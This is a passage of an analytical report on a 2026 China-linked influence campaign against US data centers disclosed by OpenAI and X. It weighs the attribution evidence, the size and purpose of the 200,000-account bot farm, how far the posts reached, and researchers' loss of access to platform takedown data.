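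The public evidence fits a single short campaign that two companies reported at different times, but some news outlets presented the cases as separate. TechRadar called OpenAI's discovery "a similar operation" that showed X's case was not isolated, and concluded from both that China-linked operators were deliberately experimenting with opposition to AI infrastructure. Axios mentioned OpenAI's findings as background without connecting them to X's. Readers of such coverage could easily conclude that China had tried once in the winter and again in the summer.

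### Whether X found the accounts independently

X has not explained how it found the 200 accounts. Its staff may have looked up the accounts in OpenAI's screenshots and then searched for others that shared their devices or logins. Or they may have found the network on their own and noticed later that it resembled the one OpenAI described. OpenAI may also have given X a list of accounts privately, as it has shared findings with other companies in other cases.

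X's choice of samples is weak evidence that its staff consulted OpenAI's report. If the 200 accounts had posted 40 different cartoons and OpenAI had published four of them, the chance that four picked at random by X would include two or more of OpenAI's is only about 4%. If the accounts had posted just eight cartoons, the chance is about 76%. So either the operators reused a small stock of pictures, or X chose its samples with OpenAI's in mind. A small stock is quite possible, because most of the posts Linvill recovered were links.

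The dates suggest that X acted independently of OpenAI. If X suspended the accounts Linvill found soon after their January posts, it caught them months before OpenAI published anything. In the tariff case, too, OpenAI noted that X appeared to have suspended a group of connected accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment.

But a platform can suspend accounts without knowing who runs them. An automated system might remove accounts as spam because someone registered 50 of them in an hour, or because they all post the same link. X may have removed the data center accounts this way in the winter and recognized them as part of a Chinese influence operation only after reading OpenAI's report. In that case, X would have found independently only that the accounts were fake. This would explain both the early suspensions and the borrowed wording, though X has not confirmed that it happened this way.

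A second opinion is worth much more when it rests on independent evidence. Suppose an investigator correctly judges nine times out of ten whether a network operates from China, and half of the networks she examines do. When she says a network is Chinese, there is a 90% chance she is right. If an equally good investigator reaches the same answer from separate evidence, with no tendency to make the same mistakes, the chance rises to about 99%. If he only reads her report and agrees with it, the chance stays at 90%.

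Two investigators who study the same posts fall somewhere between these cases. The second may catch a careless error by the first, but anything misleading in the posts is likely to mislead both. Starting from the same posts also limits what the second can learn about a campaign's size. If X had looked only for accounts resembling OpenAI's examples, it would have missed any that used other pictures, other hashtags or another company's AI.

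X's findings would have been more informative if it had discovered the accounts separately. For instance, X might have noticed that a group of accounts shared phones, traced them to an office in China, and only then found that some of their cartoons matched OpenAI's. The two companies would then have identified the same people from different evidence. X could also have compared its full list of accounts with OpenAI's to see how many each company had missed, which would have given some idea of how many neither had found.

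Still, X could have started from OpenAI's findings and then found independent evidence, since its login and device records do not depend on OpenAI's work. If X looked up one account from OpenAI's screenshots and found that it shared a phone with 50 others and had repeatedly logged in from a Chinese internet address, those records would be confirmation even though the tip came from OpenAI. X may have such records, but readers cannot tell from its announcement.

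X's data could also help answer whether the people who typed the prompts also ran the X accounts, which OpenAI left open. Suppose a ChatGPT user generated a cartoon at 10:05 and an X account posted it at 10:12, both using the same VPN address. One such case might be chance, since many customers share a VPN address. Forty such cases would strongly suggest the same people did both. A regular delay of a day or two, with different addresses, would look more like one team delivering pictures to another. The companies would have to compare records to find out, and neither has said they did.

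Linvill needed X's screenshots to find the posts, so his work is not a third independent discovery. On the day OpenAI published its report, Michigan Public quoted him as saying of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers, "We haven't found much." He thought China's social media bots were not posting much about the subject.

### What each company showed

The companies supported some of their claims much better than others. The table's OpenAI column is fuller mainly because OpenAI published a 14-page report, while X published one post.

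| Claim | What OpenAI showed | What X showed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts were fake | It called the X accounts "likely inauthentic" and described prompts from users posing as Americans | It called the accounts inauthentic and part of a bot farm, without giving its evidence | Linvill found at least 59 suspended accounts with the same hashtag and very few posts each, which fits the claim |
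| ChatGPT made the content | It said it had generated the posts' text and images, and published screenshots but not the prompts | It called the cartoons AI-generated but named no tool | They could match pictures in the two disclosures, but could not see ChatGPT's records |
| The operators were in China | It cited prompts in Simplified Chinese and the use of VPNs, and concluded that this was likely | It called the accounts "suspected Chinese", without giving reasons | They could find no direct evidence in the public posts |
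| A private company ran them for provincial government clients | It judged that this was likely, but named neither the company nor the clients | It did not address the claim | They had no company name to investigate |
| They belonged to a farm of 200,000 accounts | It did not address the claim | It gave the number, but not how it had connected the accounts | They had no list of accounts to examine |

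The two companies agree most clearly that the accounts were fake, and outsiders can help check this. Dozens of accounts each posted two or three times under the same obscure hashtag, which looks like the work of one team, even though a real homeowner might well complain about a capacity auction. Public posts can't show that every account was fake, since a few real people might have used the hashtag too. The suspensions and Linvill's match with X's screenshots make that less of a concern.

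OpenAI is best placed to determine whether ChatGPT made the content, because it can search its own records for the text and images. X's description of the cartoons as "AI-generated" is consistent with ChatGPT but would fit any image generator. Engadget concluded from X's samples that the accounts had used OpenAI's tools, but this inference depends on OpenAI's report, because X's post alone gives no reason to name ChatGPT rather than a competitor.

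OpenAI's published evidence does more to support X's conclusion that the operators were in China than X's post does to support OpenAI's. Nothing in the post would have persuaded someone who doubted OpenAI in June about where the operators were. It added only that a second company, which also has a commercial interest in data centers, had reached the same conclusion.

Neither company said that a Chinese government contractor runs the whole farm of 200,000 accounts, and the last two rows together don't establish it. The contractor may own the farm, but it may also have rented 200 accounts from a business that sells access to fake profiles. The farm could then have many customers, and the contractor's link to provincial governments would not be evidence about the others. This is a real possibility because OpenAI is uncertain who posted the material. To connect the contractor to the whole farm,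 X would need to show that the same people controlled the 200 accounts and the rest.

### From a location to the Chinese state

A "Chinese" operation can mean one whose operators were in China, one that a Chinese company ran, one that a Chinese government office paid for, or one that officials ordered. An investigator has to establish each separately, usually in that order, and there tends to be less evidence for the later ones.

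Investigators can infer a user's location from internet addresses, phone numbers, payment details, working hours and language. OpenAI disclosed two signals for the data center users, their Simplified Chinese prompts and their use of VPNs. The language narrows the possible locations but doesn't establish one, since people in Singapore and many Chinese emigrants also write in simplified characters. The VPNs are ambiguous too. They are consistent with users in China getting around OpenAI's block, but they also hide the internet addresses that would have been better evidence. OpenAI may have had other signals that it chose not to disclose. Its conclusion that the accounts "likely originated in China" seems fair given what it published. X's phrase "suspected Chinese" is no stronger a claim, and may be a weaker one.

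Identifying the operator takes a different kind of evidence, such as a company name in a document, a staff list or an email address that the same person has used elsewhere. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company. It may have relied on work reports that the users wrote and uploaded, but the passages it described concern Facebook tactics and how to avoid detection, not the company's identity.

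There is some reason to trust OpenAI on this point. Axios reported that OpenAI could not directly attribute the tariff accounts. OpenAI could have called those users police on the thin evidence of their prompts' vocabulary, but it did not, so it probably had something more specific about the data center team. Outsiders still have to take its word because it did not name the firm, which would have let reporters look up the firm's owners, job advertisements and public contracts.

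Identifying clients usually requires contracts, invoices or reports addressed to them. OpenAI wrote that the company was working for "provincial-level government clients", but did not name a province or department, or say that any of these clients had ordered the data center posts. A private client may have ordered them, or the company may have made them without an order, for example as a demonstration to win new business or to fill a quota of material about the United States.

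The cartoons' subject makes the client harder to guess, because a Chinese provincial government has no obvious interest of its own in what Maryland households pay for electricity. It might have wanted to contribute to a national goal or to impress officials in Beijing with its overseas work. The same team's attempts to harass Chinese dissidents are easier to explain as a government job, and OpenAI thought they fitted the team's apparent role in supporting the Chinese government's priorities. But a different client may have paid for the cartoons.

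State direction is the hardest step to show. It would take evidence such as an instruction from an official, a plan with targets or a record of a meeting at which somebody chose the subject. OpenAI described nothing of the kind for the data center posts. It wrote that the activity "appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports Party-state priorities", meaning a market in which private companies help Chinese authorities guide public opinion. That description fits a contractor following orders, but also one that guessed what officials would like and hoped to be paid for it later. Even an order from a provincial office would not show that the national leadership knew about the campaign.

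Others were less cautious. Five days after OpenAI's report appeared, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, published a policy brief on it by Ari Ben Am and Thomas Crehan, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had found the operators were "working on behalf of Beijing" and had warned of Beijing "testing narratives against AI infrastructure". The second quotation is OpenAI's wording, but OpenAI wrote that "PRC-origin influence operators" were doing the testing. The brief thus changed a statement about where the operators came from into one about whom they served. Radio Big Boy (2026), a radio station's website, called the operators "China-backed" and credited both companies' investigations, although X had not said that anyone backed them.

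The distinction matters for sanctions. Ben Am and Crehan recommended that the United States sanction contractors that run influence operations and the Chinese officials who order their services. To do that here, the government would need evidence identifying the company that ran the operation or any provincial official who ordered it. OpenAI may have given American authorities more details in private, but what it published is not enough to identify either.

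The Chinese Embassy in Washington responded to OpenAI's report in June, saying it was not familiar with the research but that "we firmly oppose any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard. It added that Beijing was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". This reply is little help in judging the accusation, because an embassy would probably say the same whether the operators were working for the state, working for themselves or not in China at all. The embassy does not appear to have commented publicly on X's August announcement. The contractor has not had to answer the accusation, because OpenAI did not name it.

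### The gap between the two disclosures

X published its findings 78 days after OpenAI. DiResta thought it "remarkable" that nearly three months had passed, because platforms used to talk to each other about such cases. If the companies had exchanged information promptly, each could have checked its conclusions against the other's records before publishing.

X had by then largely left the arrangements through which companies shared information about influence networks, according to an early 2024 Washington Post report that DiResta cites. Her group at Stanford also found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China.

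The 11-week delay has several possible explanations. X may have started with OpenAI's report and traced the connections from a few accounts to 200,000, which could reasonably take that long, particularly if its staff were checking that they had not included real users. X may also have finished much earlier and waited until August to publish, when data centers had become a bigger political issue. Or the investigation may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. In June, X's parent company did not answer a request for comment on OpenAI's report, and X did not mention OpenAI in its August statement.

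OpenAI was not especially quick either. The public learned of the campaign from its report about five months after the January posts, long after the accounts Linvill found had stopped posting. OpenAI has not said when it discovered the users or when it banned them. Some delay is normal, since investigators may watch a network for a while to find the rest of it, and publishing early would warn the operators.

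The effect of X's delay depends on whether any of the 200 accounts were still active in June. If X had suspended them all in the winter, they could do nothing more in those 78 days, and the delay mainly affected outside researchers, who had to wait until August for a second report on the campaign. If some were still active, X had enough information from OpenAI's report to start looking for them, and their operators had those 78 days to keep posting or move their work to new accounts.

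## What the other 199,800 accounts may have been doing

X has not explained what the rest of the farm was for, but earlier Chinese networks on the platform suggest some possibilities. In August 2019, the company, then called Twitter, announced that it had suspended a network of similar size, about 200,000 accounts connected to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong.

### Twitter's disclosures in 2019 and 2020

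The protesters opposed a bill that would have allowed Hong Kong to extradite people to mainland China. Twitter's *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019) attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and described two groups of accounts. Twitter published the tweets of 936 accounts, which it called the most active. It suspended the other 200,000 or so, a "larger, spammy network", before they were "substantially active". The operators had created many of these after Twitter's first suspensions, presumably as replacements. Most of the 200,000 had therefore probably done very little. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), an Epoch Times article, compared the two cases but mistakenly described the 200,000 as the most active part of the campaign.

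Even the 936 accounts posted mostly about things other than the protests. *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* (Uren, Thomas and Wallis, 2019), an analysis for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that only 112 of them had posted about the protests, in about 1,600 of the 3.6 million tweets. In contrast, 618 had attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman who had accused senior officials of corruption. Other tweets were about British football, Korean boy bands, Indonesian tech support and pornography.

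This mixture came largely from the accounts' previous owners. Resellers offered such accounts for a few dollars or less, and more than 630 tweets in the set contained phrases such as "test new owner". In October 2016 one account advertised its own auction, and four days later it posted "i just become the new owner, wanna be my friend?" *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives*, by the Atlantic Council's digital research group DFRLab, suggests that many of the accounts belonged to a commercial service that reposts material in bulk. One posted advertisements in 2009 and 2010, stopped for almost ten years, and then posted about Hong Kong.

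In June 2020, Twitter (2020) announced that it had removed another network it attributed to China. The network had 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers designed to inflate the core accounts' view counts and respond to their posts. The core accounts posted 348,608 tweets, or about 15 each, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey*. They wrote mainly about Hong Kong, COVID-19, Guo and Taiwan, and most had fewer than ten followers. The operators created batches of accounts on the same day and left some unused from September 2019 until March 2020, when those accounts began posting about COVID-19.

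Twitter called the 150,000 accounts amplifiers, but said only that the 200,000 were spammy and had barely been active. ASPI later counted at least 350,000 "spammy amplifier accounts" across Twitter's disclosures about China, so it treated both groups as amplifiers.

### Why the ratios are hard to compare

| Disclosure | Smaller group | Larger group | Accounts in the larger group for each one in the smaller |
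|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 936 most active accounts | About 200,000 spam accounts | About 214 |
| June 2020 | 23,750 core accounts | About 150,000 amplifiers | About 6 |
| August 2026 | 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy | About 199,800 undescribed accounts | About 999 |

The last row may not show how many accounts supported each one posting about data centers, because X picked out its 200 accounts by subject, while Twitter picked out its smaller groups by how active the accounts were or what role they played. If, for example, 5,000 accounts in the 2026 farm posted regularly, 200 of them about data centers and the other 4,800 about Taiwan, dissidents and trade, the core would be 5,000 accounts, with 39 others for each instead of 999. The 200 accounts also might not belong in a core, since those that Linvill found had posted only two or three times each.

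Comparing topic counts for both years is fairer. The 112 accounts in the 2019 network that posted about Hong Kong were about one in 1,800 of its accounts, compared with one in 1,000 for data centers in 2026. The 2019 figure is a minimum, because some of the 200,000 unpublished accounts may have posted about Hong Kong before Twitter suspended them. Still, Twitter presented the whole 2019 network as an operation about Hong Kong, so a small count for one subject is not unusual.

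### How Spamouflage works

The best-known Chinese network of this kind is Spamouflage, which researchers first identified in 2019. Its name combines "spam" and "camouflage" because the operators scatter political posts among large amounts of filler. Google calls the network DRAGONBRIDGE, and its *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* reports that most of the network's content had no political message and that only a small fraction of accounts posted about current events.

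The operators get many of their accounts secondhand. DW reported that Meta believed they had bought them largely from commercial spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh. According to Zhang, the research company Graphika traced part of the operation in April 2026 to an account-selling network whose intermediary was probably in Bangladesh.

The operators change topics in response to events. Axios' *China-linked Twitter harassment targets female Asian journalists outside China* (2022) lists Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan and COVID-19 among the network's topics, and reports that Twitter had suspended more than 400 of its accounts over the harassment. The operators also work on many platforms at once. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) says the network had targeted more than 50 apps, and links it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

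When a platform removes the accounts, the operators can open new ones and reuse old material. Graphika described a video channel that began attacking Guo in April 2019 under the same name as an earlier channel. Its first video was identical to one the earlier channel had posted by October 2018. Zhang reported that Google had closed more than 100,000 of the network's accounts by January 2023 but was still disrupting the network in 2024.

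This method is cheap, but a replacement account starts with few or no real followers and has little time to gain any if it lasts only a few weeks. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) reported that DRAGONBRIDGE still got little engagement on YouTube and Blogger despite the amount it posted.

X did not link the 2026 bot farm to Spamouflage. Like Spamouflage accounts, the data center accounts were short-lived and had almost no audience, but many other spam accounts share those traits.

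### Spam in Chinese-language searches

Some Chinese-language spam accounts have a more noticeable effect, because they fill X's search results with advertisements for pornography, escorts and gambling. The best-known case occurred in November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions after an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people. X is blocked in China, but many people there use VPNs to read news on it that they cannot find on Chinese platforms. Those who searched for a city's name in Chinese found mostly advertisements. According to an analysis cited in Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*, suspected spam at one point made up more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing".

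This does not take many accounts. Suppose real users write 30 posts an hour containing the word "Beijing", and 200 spam accounts each post three advertisements an hour containing it. The spam accounts then produce 600 of the 630 posts, or about 95%. The real posts are still up, but somebody looking for a video of a protest has to scroll past 20 advertisements for each one.

On 30 January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government did this deliberately "whenever there is political unrest", to keep its citizens from finding current information. When asked how the spam could continue after X had restricted new registrations, he said the government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" from before the restrictions. Few of these would have to be active at once, so the pool would mainly serve to replace accounts that X suspended.

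Bier gave no evidence for the number or for the government's involvement. *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, in ASPI's The Strategist, points out that X did not release data, identify the accounts or explain how it calculated the figure. It also notes that it was unclear in 2022 whether the spam was censorship or the work of advertisers exploiting popular search terms.

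There is good evidence that much of the spam is ordinary advertising. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes searches for "Australia" in Chinese that returned mostly spam on a day when an Australian broadcaster had reported on a Chinese spy. The researchers followed the gambling links and found sites that appeared to work. No account advertised both betting and sexual services, which suggests separate businesses. The accounts also posted the names of foreign cities and countries with popular sports teams, places about which a Chinese censor would have little to hide. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a Semafor reporter contacted one of the escort accounts during the 2022 protests and was asked where in Beijing the client was.

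The timing in 2022 is harder to explain as ordinary business. Mengyu Dong, a Stanford researcher, said such advertisements had existed for years but became far more frequent over the weekend of the protests, and that many came from accounts that had been silent for years. An advertiser might have activated old accounts because more people were searching for the cities where protests took place. A government office might also have paid an existing spam business to post more. X could compare the hourly volume of spam using the names of cities with and without protests. A rise only for cities with protests would not prove that the government was responsible, but a similar rise for all cities would make Bier's explanation less likely.

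The August farm would make up 2% to 4% of the pool that Bier described, but X did not say whether the farm belonged to that pool. After X's announcement, Allen Zeng, who runs the Sound of Hope radio network, complained that the spam accounts were still everywhere, "like locusts". If X had suspended the whole farm by then, the farm cannot have been the main source of the spam.

### What the other accounts could have been for

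The other accounts may have been a reserve. The 200,000 accounts that Twitter suspended in 2019 had barely been active, and DFRLab found that spammers in 2024 seemed to leave new accounts alone for about a month before using them, probably to avoid detection. But 199,800 accounts would be far too many for the data center posts alone, so a reserve of that size makes sense only if it served many campaigns. Even if the operators had used up 200 accounts every week, the reserve would have lasted about 19 years.

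They could also have been amplifiers, like the 150,000 in 2020, but they do not seem to have amplified the data center posts. The posts Linvill recovered had no engagement. If the 200 accounts had each posted two or three times, they would have made 400 to 600 posts, and if just 1% of the other accounts had each liked one, those posts would have averaged three to five likes. His data might not include likes from accounts X had already suspended, and the other accounts may have amplified posts on different subjects.

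The other accounts may also have belonged to a business that sells or rents accounts. One seller whose records DFRLab examined had about 44,000 X accounts in stock in May 2024, so 200,000 would not be extraordinary for a large dealer or a few smaller ones. Single accounts cost less than 50 cents, so a contractor could have bought 200 for under $100. Political operators seem to use such dealers. Accounts that harassed Vicky Xu, a journalist who had reported on forced labor in Xinjiang, also posted a link to an account seller's website, apparently by accident. DFRLab thought the harassment was likely state-backed. X described the accounts it investigated as "involved in influence operations", which counts somewhat against a purely commercial farm, but it may have applied that description to all of them because of what a few had posted.

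Finally, the accounts may have posted about other political subjects, which would be normal for a Chinese operation. According to Zhang, American prosecutors alleged in 2023 that a single group of Chinese police officers had run thousands of fake personas who discussed American policy, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, the war in Ukraine and COVID-19. It is less likely that most of the 200,000 accounts regularly praised China. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* estimates that only 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic pro-China accounts were active on X in 2024–2026. That estimate excludes accounts created to spread a single message and those that discussed another country's politics without mentioning China, so it would omit many accounts like the 200.

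These uses can overlap. A dealer's unsold accounts are also a reserve, and the same account can advertise a casino in March and attack a dissident in May. Perhaps the most likely arrangement is a large stock of cheap accounts, most of them idle or posting spam, from which operators took small batches to post about particular subjects. X could check this against its existing records.

| Possible use | What X's records would show |
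|---|---|
| Reserve | Few or no posts, long gaps after registration, and sudden activity after X suspended other accounts |
| Amplification | Few original posts, but many likes, replies and reposts directed at the same small group of accounts |
| Spam for hire | Advertisements for unrelated businesses, abrupt changes of language or subject, and new login locations when accounts were sold |
| Other political subjects | Original posts about a range of issues, with different batches of accounts assigned to different ones |

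Even totals for registration dates, posts per account, reposts and subjects would help tell these uses apart. Researchers no longer receive the kind of data Twitter once shared. Even those releases covered only 28,991 accounts from the Chinese networks, and Twitter deleted the other 350,000 or more without publishing their data.

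## Who saw the posts

X published no audience figures for the 200 accounts, so the best evidence comes from Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub. He found no sign that any real person had responded to the posts he recovered. However, he recovered posts from fewer than a third of the accounts, and people can read a post without leaving a public trace.

### How Linvill found the posts

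The hashtag Linvill took from X's screenshots, #capacityauction, was a good search term because few people use it. A search for #datacenters would probably have returned many posts by real people.

X does not display posts from suspended accounts, so searching the site would not have helped. The data feeds that Twitter used to offer researchers also supplied only posts that were still on the platform (Bastos, 2025, *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*). Linvill therefore relied on Clemson's stored data.

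His search returned 90 posts, all from January 2026. He identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. The Next Web, which reported what he had told Business Insider, had not reviewed his spreadsheet. Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

The reported numbers are not quite consistent. If 59 accounts each posted two or three times, as the spreadsheet indicated, they made between 118 and 177 posts, but the search found only 90. The spreadsheet may have included posts without the hashtag, in which case the search found between half and three-quarters of these accounts' posts. The 90 posts may also have come from more than 59 accounts, if the 59 were only those that got no response. A few of the others might then have received some likes, although Linvill said that no real people saw the posts.

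### What 59 accounts show about the other 141

If ten of the 200 accounts had a real audience, Linvill would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all ten in a random sample of 59. If just one account had an audience, he would have had about a 70% chance of missing it. His result therefore makes it unlikely that many of the accounts were successful, but one or two might have been.

His 59 accounts were also not a random sample, because his method was more likely to find accounts that had failed to gain an audience. He searched only suspended accounts, and those that X suspended after two or three posts had the least time to find readers. An account that lasted until the summer might have gained a following and moved on to other hashtags.

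Still, nobody has published evidence of a more successful account. If one existed, X could have shown it and would have had some reason to, since a post with 50,000 views would have made its announcement more impressive. The posts Linvill found through the hashtag in X's chosen screenshots had no engagement.

### Views without likes

Most people who read a post do not like, repost or reply to it. The automated network that Linvill and Warren studied in 2024 received about one like or repost for every 23 posts, but a typical post had several dozen views. At those rates, 90 posts would have had perhaps 3,000 views and four responses. The data center posts got no responses, so they probably did worse, but they could easily have had 1,000 views in total.

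The data center posts may have had far fewer readers than the 2024 network's. That network found readers by replying to real users, while the data center accounts mostly posted links and cartoons with hashtags. When an account has no followers, hardly anyone sees such posts except people searching for those hashtags. Linvill's claim that "no real humans" saw the posts is probably close to the truth, but a lack of engagement doesn't prove it. He may also have had view counts, though The Next Web mentions only engagement.

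High engagement can be even more misleading. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes ten accounts that posted original material and 165 bots that amplified it over a year. The bots reposted or quoted one of the ten accounts 1,938 times. Anyone who looked only at the totals might have thought that account was popular. A count of zero is easier to interpret because it means neither real users nor bots had responded when Clemson's platform recorded the post.

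### What the January dates imply

Linvill thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain a following, which would put the suspensions in the winter. But an account could have posted three times in January, gone quiet, and stayed on X until August. It would be odd for dozens of accounts to stop after two or three posts unless something had stopped them, though the operators might have finished an assignment. X could settle this by publishing the suspension dates.

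If X acted in January, it had about seven months before its announcement to count the posts' views. The totals would not have changed in that time because nobody could open the posts.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI measures the spread of influence operations with a scale devised by one of its investigators. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts operations into six categories by how far their messages travel beyond where the operators first post them. Nimmo calls each jump to a new audience a "breakout".

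| Category | How far the operation has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died out within hours |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | Spamouflage posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts responded |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the mainstream media reported it |
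| Four | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about the Qatar World Cup from a fake Iranian website |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian hackers' release of Democratic Party emails led senior officials to resign in 2016 |

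Nimmo wanted his scale to be an alternative to adding up likes and views. News outlets had reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. He pointed out that this figure omitted other platforms and did not show how often each person had seen the posts or how much of the activity was fake. Researchers can observe whether a real user, a newspaper or a senator repeated a message, but this does not show whether anybody changed their mind, so the scale measures only potential impact.

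In its June report, OpenAI placed the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in Category One. It reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity" for Data Center Bandwagon but did not give it a category. Some news reports merged the two findings and gave the data center posts the Category One rating too.

On a strict reading, the data center campaign belongs in Category Two, because OpenAI wrote that the operators' material appeared on multiple social media platforms. A Category Two campaign can still have fewer readers than a Category One campaign. A campaign with ten readers on X and ten on Facebook would be in Category Two, while one with 100,000 readers in a single community on X would be in Category One.

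The disclosures gave the posts much more publicity. Even if Linvill's 90 posts had 3,000 views in total, X's announcement, with its sample cartoons, had about 1,000 times as many within days. Nimmo warns that hostile coverage can help an operation by introducing it to a new audience. But he does not seem to count such publicity as a breakout, which he defines as a message spreading "organically". For example, he lists the Internet Research Agency as having no breakout in November 2018, when it was already notorious.

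*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral, but not those that work by building relationships or joining communities. For example, a fake neighbor might spend a year winning the trust of 60 people in a local Facebook group without any of them repeating the neighbor's claims outside the group. The operation would stay in Category One even if it persuaded all of them. The work reports found by OpenAI suggest that the operators hoped to create believable characters of this kind on Facebook.

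### Comparison with the 2022 midterms

Outsiders can learn much more when they have all the posts, as they did for six inauthentic networks that Twitter disclosed before the 2022 midterms. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) found that 84% of those networks' tweets had no likes. At that rate, about 14 of Linvill's 90 posts would have received at least one like, so the data center accounts seem to have done worse. The comparison is rough because the 2022 accounts had much longer to find followers. The 2022 total also includes retweets of other people's posts, so the 84% may overstate the share of the accounts' own tweets that got no likes.

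The six networks differed greatly in size and success.

| Network | Technical links | Accounts | Tweets | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | A few candidates responded to it |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | Its website's articles did not seem to spread widely on other platforms |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran, with some signs of Israel | 16 | 24,579 | One account had 24,319 followers |
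| Florida Anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | No tweet had more than 78 likes |
| #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | One account had 26,473 followers |
| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Its tweets about elections got little engagement |

A few accounts had most of the success. "Alicia Smith", in the Follow Back Resistance network, posted several dozen tweets that each drew more than 5,000 responses. The network is named after a practice among real activists, who promise to follow anyone who follows them. An operator can gain thousands of real followers by joining in and repeating what the group already believes. If one such account had been among the 141 that Linvill did not find, it could have had more readers than all the others combined.

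Even like counts can miss some of the ways posts reach people, as the 10Votes network shows. It produced less than 1% of the tweets, and the most successful tweet from its main account drew only 612 responses. But that account posed as a progressive advocacy group and endorsed candidates. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on his Facebook page, and John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, was among those who replied to thank it. A Washington television station also quoted one of its tweets. If the station did so on air, the network reached Category Four on Nimmo's scale. Researchers have not reported anything similar for the data center accounts.

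### How researchers lost access to takedown data

Twitter began publishing data on state-backed operations in October 2018. Twitter (2021) reported that by December 2021 it had released 37 datasets from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million tweets, and that more than 26,000 researchers had used them. In the public version, the company disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, in case it had included a real person by mistake.

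Twitter then replaced the public releases with access for a closed group, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, partly because it feared that some disclosures would put its employees in physical danger. Members had to apply and show that they could keep the data secure. In August 2022, Twitter said it would stop naming the governments or other actors behind operations, though it would still give researchers the presumed country of origin. Twitter opened applications to researchers worldwide that September.

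The consortium stalled almost immediately after Musk bought the company on 27 October. Former employees said it had accepted about 50 researchers and was preparing at least a dozen more datasets (Dang 2023, *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*). Nearly all of the 10 to 15 people who worked on it left. Twitter did not formally close the program, but by January 2023 two members said they had received no data for at least two months.

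DiResta also blames political pressure. She writes that congressional investigators and others portrayed contact between platforms, researchers and government agencies as a censorship conspiracy, and that this pressure led the Stanford Internet Observatory to close. She is describing attacks on her own group, but the staff departures alone would have stopped the releases.

Ordinary research access also became much more expensive. CJR, a journalism review, reported that researchers who had once collected millions of tweets a day for free had to pay $100 a month for 10,000. At that price, a dataset as large as the 2022 midterm data would cost about $7,100. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access EU law requires, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital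 Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix this. But access to public posts would not be enough to check the August announcement, because suspended accounts' posts are no longer public.

X still has a web page inviting researchers to join the consortium, which it calls the X Moderation Research Consortium. According to the page, members receive profiles, posts, images and videos from accounts X has linked to state operations, but the archive X offers the public ends in 2022.

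A release of this kind would largely establish the 200 accounts' audience. It would be less useful for the rest of the farm if most of the other accounts were idle, since accounts that never posted may not appear in the datasets. It also would not show whether the operators were in China. Researchers would still have to trust X's description of its technical evidence, and DiResta and colleagues noted that a skilled operator can fake signs of location.

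### The case for removing networks that fail

DiResta argues that platforms should remove fake accounts even if hardly anyone reads their posts, because the accounts become more credible the longer they stay. A new account with three posts about electricity bills is easy to ignore, but after a year of posting about football and sharing family photographs, it might have 20,000 followers when its operator decides to post about an election.

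The audience may also have been small because X removed the accounts. DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with disrupting the 2022 networks before they gained significant reach. If X suspended the data center accounts after two or three posts, it may have kept some of them from finding readers, though most would probably have failed anyway, as Chinese operations on X usually do.

Removal also has drawbacks. X may suspend real people by mistake, and operators can quickly replace cheap accounts. The risk of mistakes justifies checking the evidence and offering appeals, but it is a weak reason to leave accounts up when a platform has good evidence that they are fake. Quick replacement makes each removal less useful, but the new accounts start without followers.

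X could have suspended the accounts without publicizing the case, as platforms do with most spam. Linvill called the episode a "non-story," criticizing the attention it received, but X could still have been right to remove the accounts.

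## Whether the posts' claims about electricity were true

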